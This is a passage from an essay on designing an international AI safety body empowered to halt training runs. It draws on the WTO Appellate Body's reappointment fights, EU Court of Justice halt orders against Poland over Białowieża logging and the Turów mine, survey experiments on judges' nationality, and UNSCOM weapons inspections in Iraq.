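The legal scholar Jeffrey Dunoff and the political scientist Mark Pollack used the Chang veto to introduce what they call the judicial trilemma. They argue that a court can fully have at most two of independence, accountability and transparency, all of which governments may want. Judges are independent if they are free to decide on the facts and the law. Dunoff and Pollack define accountability narrowly, as governments' ability to refuse to reappoint a judge. Transparency means that outsiders can see how each judge voted. A judge who wants another term and whose votes are public has a reason to please the governments that control reappointment. Secret votes weaken that reason, and a single term removes most of it.

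| Court | Term | Are individual votes public? | What the design sacrifices |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Court of Justice | Six years, renewable | No | Transparency |
| WTO Appellate Body | Four years, renewable once | No; dissents were anonymous | Transparency |
| European Court of Human Rights | Nine years, not renewable | Yes | Accountability |
| International Court of Justice | Nine years, renewable | Yes | Independence |

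Secrecy did little to protect the Appellate Body's members. With only three people on a case, governments could guess who had written an anonymous dissent. When the three agreed, everyone knew that all of them supported the ruling. Chang lost his second term over Appellate Body reports he had signed jointly with others.

A safety body whose members are nominated by governments should not allow reappointment, so that it can stay independent while publishing its members' votes. Governments already influence the body by choosing nominees, and control over reappointment would add to that influence. Secret votes would give members with renewable terms some protection, but the body would lose the main benefit of nationality balance. A state that hosts a laboratory cannot be reassured by its own national's vote to stop a training run if it cannot find out how that member voted.

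Published votes still expose members to pressure after they leave. Several judges at the European Court of Human Rights told Dunoff and Pollack that single terms had not ended this pressure, because many judges are young enough to need another job at home afterward. An AI scientist who depends on a government for research funds or a security clearance might have even more to lose. The arrangement therefore suits people near the end of their careers. Posner and Yoo, who prefer members to depend on the states that appoint them, would presumably keep reappointment.

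De Búrca's *Introduction to Symposium on Jeffrey L. Dunoff and Mark A. Pollack* summarizes the symposium's five replies to the trilemma and adds doubts of her own. She would not include accountability in this sense among the aims of an international court, and would rather look for competence, fair procedure, good reasoning and timely decisions. A safety body needs all of those, and her objection fits the proposal above, which already drops reappointment.

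Mauricio Guim's objection is harder to answer. He tested the trilemma on Latin American courts and found that formal protections often failed against a determined government or criminal group. Colombia, for instance, hid the identities of criminal judges to protect them, but the names leaked. Elsewhere, judges with weak formal protection still had some independence. Single terms on a safety body would not protect a member whose government was willing to threaten her family.

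Any WTO member could block a reappointment, so an Appellate Body member had to worry about many governments besides her own. Hillman argues that being accountable to many states about equally threatens independence less than being accountable to one. But a consensus rule lets the most dissatisfied government decide the outcome, and governments with the same formal right to block did not have the same power in practice. In 2017 she thought the balance might shift back towards independence if no other country copied the American tactic and governments worked to strengthen the Appellate Body, but the United States went on to disable it alone.

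Isabelle Van Damme reads the US veto of Chang's reappointment as a message to the whole Appellate Body about how it should interpret the treaties. Her reading fits the evidence better than the view that the veto was meant to hold Chang accountable for his own decisions, since the United States later blocked candidates who had never decided a case there.

### Control through vacancies

Hillman recommended longer, non-renewable terms for the Appellate Body. Such terms would have protected Chang but would not have saved the institution, because WTO members would still have had to agree on a successor when each term ended.

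In the nine-member safety body described earlier, with equal seats and neutral members, the host government could prevent any halt by blocking two appointments. If the host's members are loyal to it, five of the other six must vote for a halt. If appointments require consensus, the host could keep two of those six seats empty. Only four possible votes for a halt would remain, so no order could pass, however strong the evidence. If members serve nine years and one term expires each year, the host would wait at most five years for two of those seats to become vacant. The others could retaliate by blocking the host's nominees, but this would only remove votes against a halt.

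Such a host would never have to disobey an order to halt, which would make its conduct harder for other states to punish. The WTO's rules say that vacancies "shall be filled as they arise", so critics can accuse the United States of breaking them, but the other members cannot fill the seats because appointments require consensus. Rules that keep members in office until successors arrive, or that let a majority appoint after a deadline, would reduce a host's power to disable the body by blocking appointments.

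If large training runs instead needed the safety body's permission, a body with no members could not approve any. The host would then have a strong reason to fill the seats quickly, while its rival might prefer to leave them empty.

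## Halt orders from the EU Court of Justice: the Białowieża forest and the Turów mine

In 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union (EU) ordered Poland to stop logging in the Białowieża forest, and in 2021 it ordered Poland to stop digging lignite, or brown coal, at the Turów mine. Both times it demanded an immediate stop before it had decided whether the activity was illegal, whereas most of the rulings discussed so far came at the end of a long case and left the losing state to work out what to change. Poland stopped most of the logging after the Court threatened a fine, but it never stopped the mining, even as a fine accumulated. No Polish judge took part in any of these orders, so the judges' nationality cannot explain why Poland responded differently.

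### Stopping first and deciding later

Interim measures are temporary orders that protect one side until the final judgment. The main logging order, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *European Commission v Republic of Poland* (2017), sets out the test for granting them. The applicant must have an arguable case, which requires only a serious disagreement of law or fact with no obvious answer. The case must also be urgent, meaning that waiting for the final judgment would probably cause serious and irreparable harm. In judging urgency, the Court assumes that the applicant may win. It also weighs the harm from stopping the activity against the harm from letting it continue.

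The Court applied a low threshold for urgency in the Białowieża case. Scientists disagreed about whether felling spruces infested with bark beetle would save the forest or damage it, and the judges did not try to settle the question. They relied on the precautionary principle, under which authorities may act against a serious danger before science has proved it. They held that the matter was urgent because no evidence ruled out irreversible damage beyond reasonable doubt.

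A safety body using this test could halt the hypothetical laboratory's training run without first deciding whether the testers had misread their results. That would help when evidence is unclear and time is short, but the host would have more reason to fear the body, because a false alarm could also pass the test.

### One judge or fifteen

Every member state, including Poland, has one judge on the Court, but most cases go to smaller benches. The Statute of the Court of Justice of the European Union lets the Court's president decide on interim measures alone, though the vice-president usually does this. A Grand Chamber of fifteen judges sits if a member state involved in the case requests it, but the Statute is unclear on whether a state can insist on this for interim measures.

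At the EU Court of Justice, no party may ask for a different bench because of a judge's nationality, or because the bench lacks a judge of its own nationality. At the International Court of Justice, by contrast, a state without a judge of its nationality on the bench can name a judge for the case. Even when a Polish judge sits on a case at the EU Court, he or she can tell Poland little about how the judges decided it, because the Court keeps its votes secret.

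Under the Statute, judges also stay in office until their successors take over, so a government could not empty this court by blocking appointments, as the United States did with the WTO's Appellate Body.

Poland never formally asked for a Polish judge in either case, but the bar on nationality challenges would have made such a request inadmissible. Its silence is therefore weak evidence that it did not want one.

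### The Białowieża forest

Białowieża, on Poland's border with Belarus, includes some of Europe's last primeval forest. In March 2016 the environment minister, Jan Szyszko, approved more logging there, including in areas where foresters had previously left the trees alone. The European Commission, the EU's executive, took Poland to court on 20 July 2017. A week later, before Poland had submitted its reply, the Court's vice-president, the Italian judge Antonio Tizzano, provisionally ordered the logging to stop.

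The logging continued. According to a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2017), the Commission complained at a September hearing that Poland had ignored the order, and it soon asked for a daily fine. Its evidence included satellite images. Poland replied that it was felling trees only for public safety, which Tizzano's order allowed. A news report from that November, *Poland faces 100,000 euros a day fine*, lists the safety of mushroom pickers among Poland's reasons.

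Poland then asked for the Grand Chamber to hear the case. The request came so late that the Court could have refused it, but Tizzano referred the case to the Grand Chamber. Its fifteen judges included nationals of Hungary, Slovakia, Lithuania, Romania and Bulgaria, which, like Poland, had joined the EU in 2004 or later. The Polish judge, Marek Safjan, was not on the panel.

Poland argued that stopping the logging would let the beetle spread and cause environmental damage worth 3.24 billion zlotys, or about €757 million, and it wanted the Commission to deposit that amount as security. The judges refused, and on 20 November 2017 they confirmed the halt. They also narrowed the safety exception so that Poland could fell a dangerous tree only if a warning sign or a temporary ban on visitors would not be enough. Poland had to prove this each time, for example with photographs taken before and after.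 A host ordered to stop training an AI model might similarly claim that further runs were safety tests, so a halt order needs equally narrow exceptions.

The Court gave Poland 15 days to report what it had done. It did not fine Poland that day, but said that if it later found a breach, the fine would be at least €100,000 a day from the date Poland received the order.

Large-scale logging then stopped. Poland had obeyed the halt order four months late, and the Court never imposed the fine. Szyszko lost his post in January 2018. On 17 April the Court ruled that the logging plan had broken EU law, and his successor cancelled it the following month. In 2021 the Commission complained that Poland had still not fully carried out the April judgment.

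### The Turów mine

The Turów mine lies close to the Czech border, and groundwater flows into it from the Czech side. Poland extended the mine's licence to 2026 without assessing its environmental effects, and the Czech Republic sued in February 2021. On 21 May the Court's vice-president, by then Rosario Silva de Lapuerta of Spain, ordered Poland to stop mining immediately. She had been one of the fifteen judges in the logging case, but this time she decided alone.

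The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Poland must immediately cease lignite extraction activities in the Turów mine* (2021) sets out the reasons the Court's Vice-President gave for the order. Falling groundwater could threaten the drinking water of Czech communities, and that damage could not be undone. Poland argued that the neighbouring power station would have to close permanently, but she found this unproven and said that money could compensate workers for lost jobs. She also treated the underground barrier Poland was building to hold back the water as further evidence of the danger. An AI laboratory might be slower to take precautions if it expected judges to use them against it.

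The mine's operator announced the same day that it would not stop. The prime minister, Mateusz Morawiecki, also refused, and Kosc (2021), in *Poland says it will not comply with EU court’s order*, reported that the government's reason was energy security. In June the Czech government asked for a fine of €5 million a day. Poland asked Silva de Lapuerta to lift the halt and send both requests to the Grand Chamber, arguing that a single judge should not be able to fine a member state. She refused, and on 20 September set the fine at €500,000 a day. The order, which the University of Copenhagen's *MRF 2021.197* (2021) reproduces in Danish, barely explains how she reached that figure.

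Poland kept mining and did not pay the fine. It settled with the Czech Republic on 3 February 2022, promising €45 million in compensation and measures to protect the water, and the Czech Republic dropped its case. On the same day, one of the Court's legal advisers, Advocate General Priit Pikamäe, recommended a ruling against Poland.

The fine had run for 137 days, and the Commission deducted about €68.5 million from EU money due to Poland. Poland argued that the settlement had cancelled the debt, but lost its final appeal in January 2026 (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court of Justice dismisses Poland’s appeal*, 2026).

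On 21 May 2026, exactly five years after the first Turów order, Poland sued the Court itself for the money. The General Court, a lower court within the same institution, will hear the claim. In *Poland Tests EU Law Again* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), the legal scholar Robert Grzeszczak does not excuse Poland's disobedience, but he thinks Silva de Lapuerta should have explained why she could decide alone despite Poland's request for a Grand Chamber. He also doubts that the need for speed justified her deciding alone, because her two orders took 83 and 105 days. Groups of judges at the European Court of Human Rights have granted interim measures in cases between states within a day, which suggests that a nine-member safety body could vote on a halt without dangerous delay.

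### Why Poland stopped logging but not mining

| Date of order | Bench | Fine | Poland's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 July 2017 (logging) | One judge, Italian | None | Logging continued |
| 20 November 2017 (logging) | Fifteen judges, none Polish | At least €100,000 a day, threatened | Large-scale logging stopped |
| 21 May 2021 (mining) | One judge, Spanish | None | Mining continued |
| 20 September 2021 (mining) | The same judge | €500,000 a day, imposed | Mining continued until the settlement and after it |

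Only one of these orders came from a large bench, and Poland obeyed it, so its complaint about single judges may have been sincere. Polish commentators shared the complaint. *Is Turów mine case a loss for the EU Court of Justice* (2021), published by the Polish think tank Klub Jagielloński, described the first Turów order as a "one-person decision" by "the Spanish judge".

But Poland had already refused to stop mining before it asked for more judges. The Grand Chamber's logging order also came with the first threat of a fine, so it is hard to separate the effect of the larger bench from that of the threatened fine. Poland has also obeyed an order from a single judge. In October 2018 Silva de Lapuerta, again sitting alone, told Poland to suspend a law that forced many of its Supreme Court judges to retire early. Those judges went back to work within days, and parliament changed the law the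 next month, before the Grand Chamber had confirmed her order.

The size of the fine does not explain the difference by itself either, since Poland gave in to the smaller one. But the two fines differed greatly relative to the cost of stopping. The Czech government estimated that closing Turów for a year would cost about €3 billion, or €8.2 million a day. The fine was a sixteenth of that, and even the €5 million a day that the Czechs requested would have been cheaper than obeying. The Czechs had a reason to exaggerate, since they wanted a large fine, but even at a quarter of their estimate, stopping would have cost four times as much as paying the fine.

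In the logging case, by contrast, the fine would have exceeded the value of the timber. According to the Commission, felling in the forest produced a little over 35,000 cubic metres of wood in roughly the first half of 2017. At that pace, a fine of €100,000 a day would have come to about €500 per cubic metre, many times the price of spruce timber. Poland's estimate that stopping would cause €757 million in damage would change this result, but it came from a legal formula for compensating the loss of woodland. The judges also noted that the halt would probably last only a few months. Poland could fell the trees later if it won, whereas it claimed that the Turów power station could never restart once shut down.

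Domestic politics probably mattered too, but less than it first appears. Morawiecki became prime minister in December 2017 and wanted better relations with the EU, which may explain why he dismissed Szyszko. But the large-scale logging had stopped before the dismissal, and Morawiecki later refused to stop the mine. *EU court imposes emergency ban on logging in Białowieża Forest*, by the environmental law group ClientEarth, notes that Szyszko had given way to a similar measure ten years earlier, when he withdrew a plan for a road through the Rospuda valley. The dispute over the Turów fine has also outlasted Morawiecki's government, and the government that sued in 2026 is friendlier to the EU.

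The cost of stopping relative to the fine is the explanation that best fits both cases, but two cases cannot prove it. A difference in public feeling would also fit, since environmental activists in Poland had protested against the logging for months, while the mine and its power station supported thousands of jobs.

The logging case refutes the strict claim that a state obeys a halt order only if one of its nationals helped decide it. It does not show whether Poland would have joined a court on which it had no judge. No one can tell whether a Polish judge's vote against the mine would have changed Morawiecki's mind, because no Polish judge had the chance to vote in that case.

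### Whether the EU is too special a case

A sceptic could say that these cases are weak evidence about how rival AI powers would behave. Poland sells most of its exports to other EU countries and receives more from the EU budget than it pays in, and its courts apply EU law every day. These ties give its government strong reasons to obey an order it dislikes, whoever the judges are, and stronger reasons to stay in the EU. The United States and China have no such ties to each other.

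The objection is strongest on money. In *Answer given by Mr Sinkevičius on behalf of the European Commission*, the EU's environment commissioner told the European Parliament, while the Turów fine was still accumulating, that the Commission could recover unpaid fines from EU funds and saw no need for other measures. Poland could not prevent this. A safety body set up by rival powers would have no payments to withhold unless its members created some, for instance by each depositing a large sum when they joined.

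The shared legal order secured less acceptance from Poland than the objection assumes. In December 2023, Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled in *A (periodic) penalty payment or a lump-sum payment imposed by the CJEU* that both the fines and interim measures ordered by a single judge violated the Polish constitution. The majority argued that the EU court's judges had created the power to fine without Poland's consent, much as American officials complained about new obligations at the WTO. The Tribunal's own authority was disputed by then, because the European Court of Human Rights had found that one of the Tribunal's judges held his seat unlawfully. Still, the ruling shows that a state can belong to a common legal order and have a judge on its highest court, yet reject that court's power to enforce a halt.

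Turów also makes the objection more worrying for a safety body. The EU had more power over Poland than any AI treaty is likely to have over a great power, and it collected the fine in full, but the mine kept operating. A government that believes it is close to a decisive lead in AI could lose far more by stopping than Poland would have lost by closing one coal mine, and it might refuse to pay a fine large enough to outweigh that loss. A short pause would be easier to accept. If the laboratory can save the partly trained model and resume later, the host loses time but keeps its work, which makes the halt more like the one in the forest. However, even a few weeks could seem too long if a competitor outside the project keeps training.

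## Survey experiments on who decides and whether the public accepts it

The two Polish cases differed in so many ways that it is hard to isolate the effect of the judges. Survey experiments avoid this problem. Researchers give everyone the same story except for one randomly varied detail, such as a judge's nationality, and compare the answers. If the groups differ by more than chance would produce, that detail caused the difference. However, the answers come from ordinary people reading an invented story, whereas governments are the ones that obey or defy halt orders.

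### A Chinese judge's deciding vote

Han and Li (2024), in *Erosion of International Organizations’ Legitimacy under Superpower Rivalry*, tested how Americans react when a Chinese judge decides a case against their country. They argue that people use nationality as a shortcut because most know little about international courts. If the person in charge comes from a rival superpower, the public may suspect that the decision serves the rival. If the rival is also authoritarian and has a reputation for cheating, people may think the court undemocratic and its ruling unfair.

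In August 2020, 1,451 Americans completed the online survey. They read a short description of the International Court of Justice, including the fact that its president breaks ties. They then read that another country had sued the United States for breaking international law, that the judges had split 7–7, and that the president had cast the deciding vote against the United States. Such ties are rare but have happened. Everyone read about an American loss, because people on the winning side have little reason to question a court.

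Han and Li divided the respondents at random into three groups:

- The control group learned nothing about the president's nationality and saw a photograph of the whole bench.
- The Chinese-judge group read that the president was Chinese and saw a photograph of the court's Chinese judge.
- The other-judge group read the same story about a judge from Jamaica, Japan, Russia, Uganda or the United Kingdom, with a photograph.

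Without the other-judge group, nobody could rule out that naming and picturing any individual judge would have changed the answers.

Respondents then rated their agreement with four statements: that the court should continue to make rulings, that it is necessary, that it serves an important role in the world, and that they sympathized with its goals. Han and Li combined the answers into a legitimacy score from 0 to 1, with a statistical model that gives more weight to the statements that best separate the court's supporters from its critics. Adding up the answers instead gave similar results.

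The Chinese judge lowered the score by 0.074, or 7.4 points on a 100-point scale. A drop that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand experiments. The five other judges, including the Russian, made no significant difference, either together or separately. Most respondents still regarded the court as legitimate after reading that it had ruled against their country, and 499 of them, about a third, fully agreed with all four statements.

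It is less clear whose minds the Chinese judge changed. Han and Li write that people who already thought the court highly legitimate did not change their views, and that the effect came from those less convinced. But they report that the share of people at the top of the scale was almost half as large in the Chinese-judge group as in the others. Because they assigned people to groups at random, each group should have started with about the same share of firm supporters, so some of those in the Chinese-judge group must have moved down the scale.

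The result for the Russian judge also calls for some caution. If the three groups were about equal in size, fewer than a hundred people read about him, and the experiment could easily have missed an effect of a few points. It provides good evidence that a Chinese judge reduces Americans' support for the court, but much weaker evidence that a Russian judge has no effect.

Han and Li also asked respondents whether the ruling was fair, whether the court was undemocratic, and whether it should be allowed to tell the United States what to do. They estimate that doubts about fairness account for 34 per cent of the drop, or about 2.5 points, and doubts about whether the court was democratic account for 25 per cent. These shares are less reliable than the estimate of the drop because Han and Li could randomly assign the judge's nationality, but not people's opinions of the ruling. Someone who had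 already lost confidence in the court might call its ruling unfair for that reason.

### Rivalry, race and dislike of China

The survey took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, when American hostility to China was high, so the result might have reflected a passing mood or racial prejudice. Han and Li repeated the experiment in April 2021, after Joe Biden became president. Among 659 Americans, the Chinese judge lowered the court's legitimacy by the same margin as before. Among 667 British adults, who read that the court had ruled against the United Kingdom, the judge's nationality made no difference.

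Han and Li had expected this. British opinion of China had also worsened, but Britain is not competing with China to be the leading power. If dislike of China were enough to produce the effect, the effect should have appeared in Britain too. An explanation based on rivalry also fits the American complaint in 1985 about Warsaw Pact judges, since the Soviet Union was then the rival superpower.

Race seems an unlikely explanation. The Japanese judge did the court no measurable harm, though few people read about him. In *Racial Representation and Leadership at International Organizations*, Chow, Han and Li (2020) gave respondents a story about sexual abuse by United Nations peacekeepers and varied the race of the UN leader responsible. Respondents rated the East Asian leader more ethical, competent and trustworthy than the African or white leader.

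Rivalry is still only a plausible explanation for the two countries' results, because Britons and Americans differ in many ways besides their countries' relations with China, including how they regard international courts. Han and Li also left the other-judge group out of both 2021 surveys to save money. The second American survey confirms that a Chinese judge does worse than a judge of unstated nationality, but it can't show whether a Russian or Jamaican judge would have done better.

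### Questions the experiment did not test

The experiment varied the nationality of one judge who voted against the United States. Han and Li did not tell participants whether an American judge had sat on the case or how that judge had voted. Their results therefore do not show whether Americans accept a loss more readily when an American helped decide it, which is the main claim of the argument for balance. Han and Li also did not test a bench with equal numbers of American and Chinese judges, or a Chinese judge who voted for the United States.

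The four statements are about the court in general, and none is about whether the United States should obey the ruling. They come closer to measuring whether people want their country to stay under a court's authority than whether they want it to carry out an order they dislike.

Han and Li warn that a judge who breaks a tie probably affects opinion more than one who just sits on the bench. But on a safety body with equal seats, the rival's members would often have similarly decisive votes. In the nine-member body described earlier, if all the host's members vote against a halt, at least two of the five votes needed must come from the rival's nationals. The host's government could then truthfully tell its public that the rival's members had stopped the country's training run.

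The effect might be smaller when a rival holds two of five votes than when one Chinese judge decides alone. It might disappear if one of the host's own members also voted for the halt. A body made up entirely of neutral members would have no rival votes, and the judges from Jamaica, Japan, Uganda and the United Kingdom did not measurably reduce Americans' support for the court. A losing public would therefore probably accept neutral members more readily than the rival's, but it is unclear whether it would also want a member of its own.

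### Losing compared with who decides

Other researchers have varied what a court decided, and the decision often affects public support considerably. In *Home-State Interest, Nationalism, and the Legitimacy of the International Criminal Court*, Carrington and Sigsworth (2021) surveyed a nationally representative sample in the United Kingdom. How legitimate people considered the court depended strongly on whether they thought its actions served British interests, and the size of this effect varied with how nationalist they were. British respondents may therefore care little about a Chinese judge and still withdraw support from a court that acts against Britain.

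Madsen and colleagues, cited in Zvobgo and Chaudoin's *Complementarity and Public Views on Overlapping Domestic and International Courts* (2022), compared the two influences directly. In early 2020 they surveyed about 3,000 people in each of Denmark, France, Poland, Spain and the United Kingdom. Respondents read about someone who challenged a government decision in a national court and then in a European one. The researchers varied who won and whether the European court overruled the national court.

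The table gives the effect, in percentage points, of a win for the person challenging the government.

| Story | Agreement with the decision | Support for carrying it out | Acceptance of European courts' authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign criminal facing deportation | −46 | −8.5 | −10.4 |
| Person fined for burning a Quran | −22 | −4.2 | −5.3 |
| Borrower facing eviction | +24 | +5.5 | +6.1 |

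By contrast, acceptance of European courts' authority did not change in any of the stories when the European court overruled the national one. Support for carrying out the decision fell by about five points in Denmark and four in the United Kingdom, and hardly at all elsewhere. People who identified only with their own country, and not as Europeans, reacted more strongly than others to the foreigner's winning, but not to the overruling.

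The first two columns of the table show that many people disagreed with a decision but still thought their government should carry it out. This is somewhat encouraging for a safety body, which would need the same diffuse support. Such support existed even for courts that many respondents distrusted.

These results do not show that a judge's nationality is unimportant. Choosing between a national and a European court is different from choosing between an American and a Chinese judge, and the European story did not mention the judges. All the cases also concerned individual rights, and people might mind outside control more when national security is at stake, as it would be if a foreign-led majority halted a country's most advanced AI project. The 7.4 points for a Chinese judge cannot be ranked against the figures in the table, because the questions and scales were different and none of Han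 and Li's respondents read about an American win.

Explaining that a body's rules are fair may not make up for its unpopular decisions. The International Criminal Court may investigate only if a country's own authorities fail to do so, and its prosecutors often mention this limit to answer the charge that they are interfering. Zvobgo and Chaudoin tested this argument on a total of 10,402 people in Georgia, Israel, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States. It raised support for the court's investigations slightly in Israel and lowered it in South Africa and the United States.

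A safety body could similarly promise to act only when the host's own regulator had failed to. That promise might persuade governments to join, but it may do little to calm the public after a halt order, and it could even backfire in the United States.

### Panels mixed by race and gender

People sometimes respond to who sits on an international body. In a 2019 survey reported in *Descriptive Legitimacy and International Organizations*, Chow and Han (2022) asked 2,557 Americans to imagine that the UN's refugee agency had sent eight experts to investigate the treatment of refugees at the Mexican border. Some respondents saw photographs of eight white men, and others saw panels that were mixed by race, gender or both. Half read a report that criticized the United States, and half read one that found no fault.

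When the panel consisted of white men, 38.9 per cent thought the process fair, compared with 52.4 per cent when it was mixed by both race and gender. Trust in the panel rose from 42.5 to 54.3 per cent. Panels mixed only by race or only by gender were rated little better than panels of white men. This supports Torbisco-Casals's view that diversity should go beyond nationality, at least as a claim about American opinion.

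A halt order would resemble the critical report, where the benefit of a mixed panel was narrower. The fully mixed panel still raised the share who called the process fair, from 42.4 to 52.2 per cent, but it did not significantly change how many people thought the outcome good for Americans.

The report's conclusions mattered more to partisans. Among Republicans, 65 per cent called the process fair when the panel found no fault with the United States, and 58 per cent of Democrats did so when the panel was critical. The mixed panel had no significant effect on Republicans. If a halt order divided Americans by party, a mixed panel might therefore reassure mainly those least opposed to the order.

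Chow and Han wondered whether respondents had taken the faces in the photographs as signs of nationality. In 2021 they surveyed another 2,901 Americans and showed some of them photographs labelled with the names of four European and four Latin American countries. The labels did not change the results. This fits the finding that most foreign judges did not reduce support for the International Court of Justice. However, none of the eight countries was a rival of the United States, so a panel that is popular for its diversity could still lose support if one of its members came from China.

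### One bench and two publics

A Chinese member of a safety body might make its orders easier to accept in China and harder to accept in the United States, and an American member might do the reverse. Of these four reactions, Han and Li's experiment measured only the American reaction to a Chinese judge.

They think that the Chinese public might react similarly to American control of bodies such as the World Bank, but left this for later research. A newer study from China, *Does shaming make non-compliance with international court rulings costlier?* (2025), examines whether public criticism reduces support for a government that defies an international court. It is relevant to how a ruling could be enforced but doesn't address who should make it.

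A Chinese survey taken before the 2016 South China Sea award provides some evidence of how Chinese people regard outside judges in general. A majority of respondents supported international arbitration of the country's territorial disputes, according to Good Authority's *Here’s what China’s people really think about the South China Sea*. About 60 per cent expected China to win at least in part, and 20 per cent expected it to lose.

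This optimism probably explains much of the support. Asia Society's *Surveys Found Majority of Chinese Actually Supported South China Sea Arbitration* describes an earlier survey, from 2013, in which respondents were on average more than 91 per cent certain that China's claims were right. People this sure of winning have not yet had to decide whether they would accept a loss, or whether a Chinese arbitrator would make it easier to accept.

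None of these surveys measured whether a public's suspicion of a rival's member outweighs its trust in its own member. To find out, researchers would have to run the same experiment in both countries, vary whether the bench is balanced, neutral or dominated by one side, and tell respondents how their own national voted.

### How far public opinion binds governments

A government that defies a trusted court risks accusations at home that it is undermining the rule of law. In *Public Opinion and the Legitimacy of International Courts*, Voeten (2013) hypothesizes that this is the main way public opinion could make governments obey. *A WTO Ruling Matters* (Matsumura, 2019) provides some experimental support, finding that people became less willing to support their own government's breach of a trade agreement when the WTO had ruled against it.

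Public opinion can also push a government towards defiance. In 2005 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the United Kingdom could not deny the vote to all prisoners. In a later poll that Voeten cites, 76 per cent of Britons opposed letting any prisoner vote, and the House of Commons rejected the change by 234 votes to 22. Support for the court itself fell sharply. In 1996, 71 per cent of Britons favoured it, but by 2011 only 24 per cent wanted to remain under its authority and 55 per cent wanted to leave.

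The court's British judge, Nicolas Bratza, had joined the majority in the prisoner case. If the argument for balance is right, his vote should have been strong evidence that the ruling was honest, but it did not persuade Parliament, and few voters are likely to have heard of it. A national judge's vote can reassure only people who know about it, and in this case most people cared much more about the result. Still, the government did not simply follow the polls. Britain stayed in the court, and the prisoner dispute eventually ended with minor administrative changes.

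Chinese voters cannot remove their government, but *The Domestic Political Consequences of Global Economic Expansion in Rising Powers* cites research which found that its leaders respond to public opinion on foreign as well as domestic policy. Chinese diplomats often tell other countries that opinion at home limits what they can concede. Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific* points out that such claims also put pressure on the other side, so they are not always evidence of a real constraint.

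The South China Sea case suggests that public opinion constrains governments only loosely. A majority of those surveyed favoured arbitration, but the Chinese government refused it anyway. Before the ruling, officials and state media repeatedly told the public that the tribunal had no authority, which Good Authority suggests may have been meant to soften a defeat. A government with this much influence over the news can shape public opinion about a ruling before it is issued.

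American officials can do something similar on a smaller scale, because few people follow international courts closely. Han and Li connect their findings to the American blockade of the WTO's Appellate Body, which they attribute partly to a widespread belief that China manipulates trade rules. But none of the official American complaints was about the members' nationalities. Public suspicion of China may have made the blockade easier to defend without causing it.

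Han and Li's control group had not heard where the judge came from, and in practice the public would often learn this from its own government. The 7.4 points therefore roughly measure how much support a government could take from a court by drawing attention to a rival's vote. A government that had already decided to defy a halt order would have reason to mention the vote, while one that meant to comply could keep quiet. A rival's member might therefore make defiance politically easier at home, even if the government's decision had nothing to do with nationality.

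## Weapons inspectors rejected for their nationality: Iraq and Iran

An order to stop an activity is of little use if nobody is allowed to check that it has stopped. Satellites could photograph the felled trees in Białowieża, but a data centre looks the same from above whatever its computers are doing. The safety body would probably have to send inspectors inside the hypothetical laboratory to confirm a halt, and the host would want to know which countries they came from.

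Iraq and Iran both objected to weapons inspectors from particular countries. The UN eventually replaced the inspectors in Iraq with a new body that recruited differently, yet Iraq kept the new inspectors out for almost three years. Iran used a legal right to refuse individual inspectors, which weakened inspections without breaking its agreement.

### Inspectors on loan from governments

After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres and its nuclear weapons programme. An economic embargo would stay in place until it did. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, handled the nuclear part, and the Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to handle the rest.

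UNSCOM had few employees of its own. Its spokesman, Ewen Buchanan, explained in Buchanan and Krasno's *Yale-UN Oral History Interview* (2001) that governments supplied and paid the professional staff, while the UN paid the secretaries, accountants and travel clerks. An inspector from the British army stayed on the army's payroll and got about $100 a day from the UN for hotels and other local costs. The British Foreign Office supplied and paid Buchanan himself. Governments also provided much of the equipment, including German helicopters and French gas masks.

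This was partly because UNSCOM was short of money, which its first chairman spent much of his time trying to raise. It was also because people who could recognise a hidden nerve-gas plant were hard to find outside the governments that had employed them.

UNSCOM's inspectors, who were on government salaries, evidently did their technical job. In early 1999 Brazil's UN ambassador, Celso Amorim, chaired a panel that reviewed UNSCOM's record. Amorim (1999), in *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels*, reported that UNSCOM had accounted for 817 of Iraq's 819 imported long-range missiles and dealt with more than 88,000 chemical munitions. It had also uncovered a biological weapons programme whose full extent Iraq hid until 1995, and had the programme's main factory destroyed. The panel concluded that the bulk of Iraq's banned programmes was gone. Some governments, however,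 also wanted other things from the inspectors.

### Iraq expels the Americans

In November 1997 Iraq complained that the United States dominated UNSCOM, and it expelled the six American inspectors then in Baghdad. UNSCOM's chairman, the Australian diplomat Richard Butler, called the complaint "distasteful and wrong". He withdrew most of his team of about 100 rather than carry on without the Americans.

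A week later, after coming close to a military clash, Iraq agreed to take everyone back, Americans included. Russia's foreign minister, Yevgeny Primakov, brokered the return, and Russia promised to work for an early end to the embargo. According to IPS's *U.N. Seeks Diversity for Weapons Monitors in Iraq* (1997), 77 inspectors returned, only four of them American. Butler attributed the lower number of Americans to routine rotation, but UNSCOM's governing commission was already discussing a more international team, which Iraq's ambassador called "gratifying".

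Six Americans in a team of a hundred is hardly domination. Iraq had a better case about senior posts and equipment, because Butler's deputy, Charles Duelfer, was American, and an American spy plane photographed Iraqi sites for UNSCOM.

Iraq also objected to where inspectors went, whatever their nationality. Its ambassador wanted some military bases and Saddam Hussein's palaces to be off limits. In February 1998 the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, negotiated a compromise under which diplomats of his choosing would accompany inspectors to eight presidential sites. The argument for balance recommends witnesses of this kind, and Iraq did open all eight sites that spring. But on 5 August it banned all weapons inspections, by the IAEA as well as UNSCOM, although the IAEA's chief, Mohamed ElBaradei, was Egyptian. On 31 October it banned monitoring too. The inspectors left on 16 December 1998,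 just before American and British air strikes.

### What the United States learned from UNSCOM

Three weeks after the December strikes, two American newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM to spy on Saddam Hussein's security services, and that the information had helped it choose targets. According to Arms Control Association's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, the US government confirmed that it had installed equipment in Iraq, at UNSCOM's request, to intercept coded radio messages. It had given Butler and Duelfer the intercepted material relevant to weapons and kept the rest.

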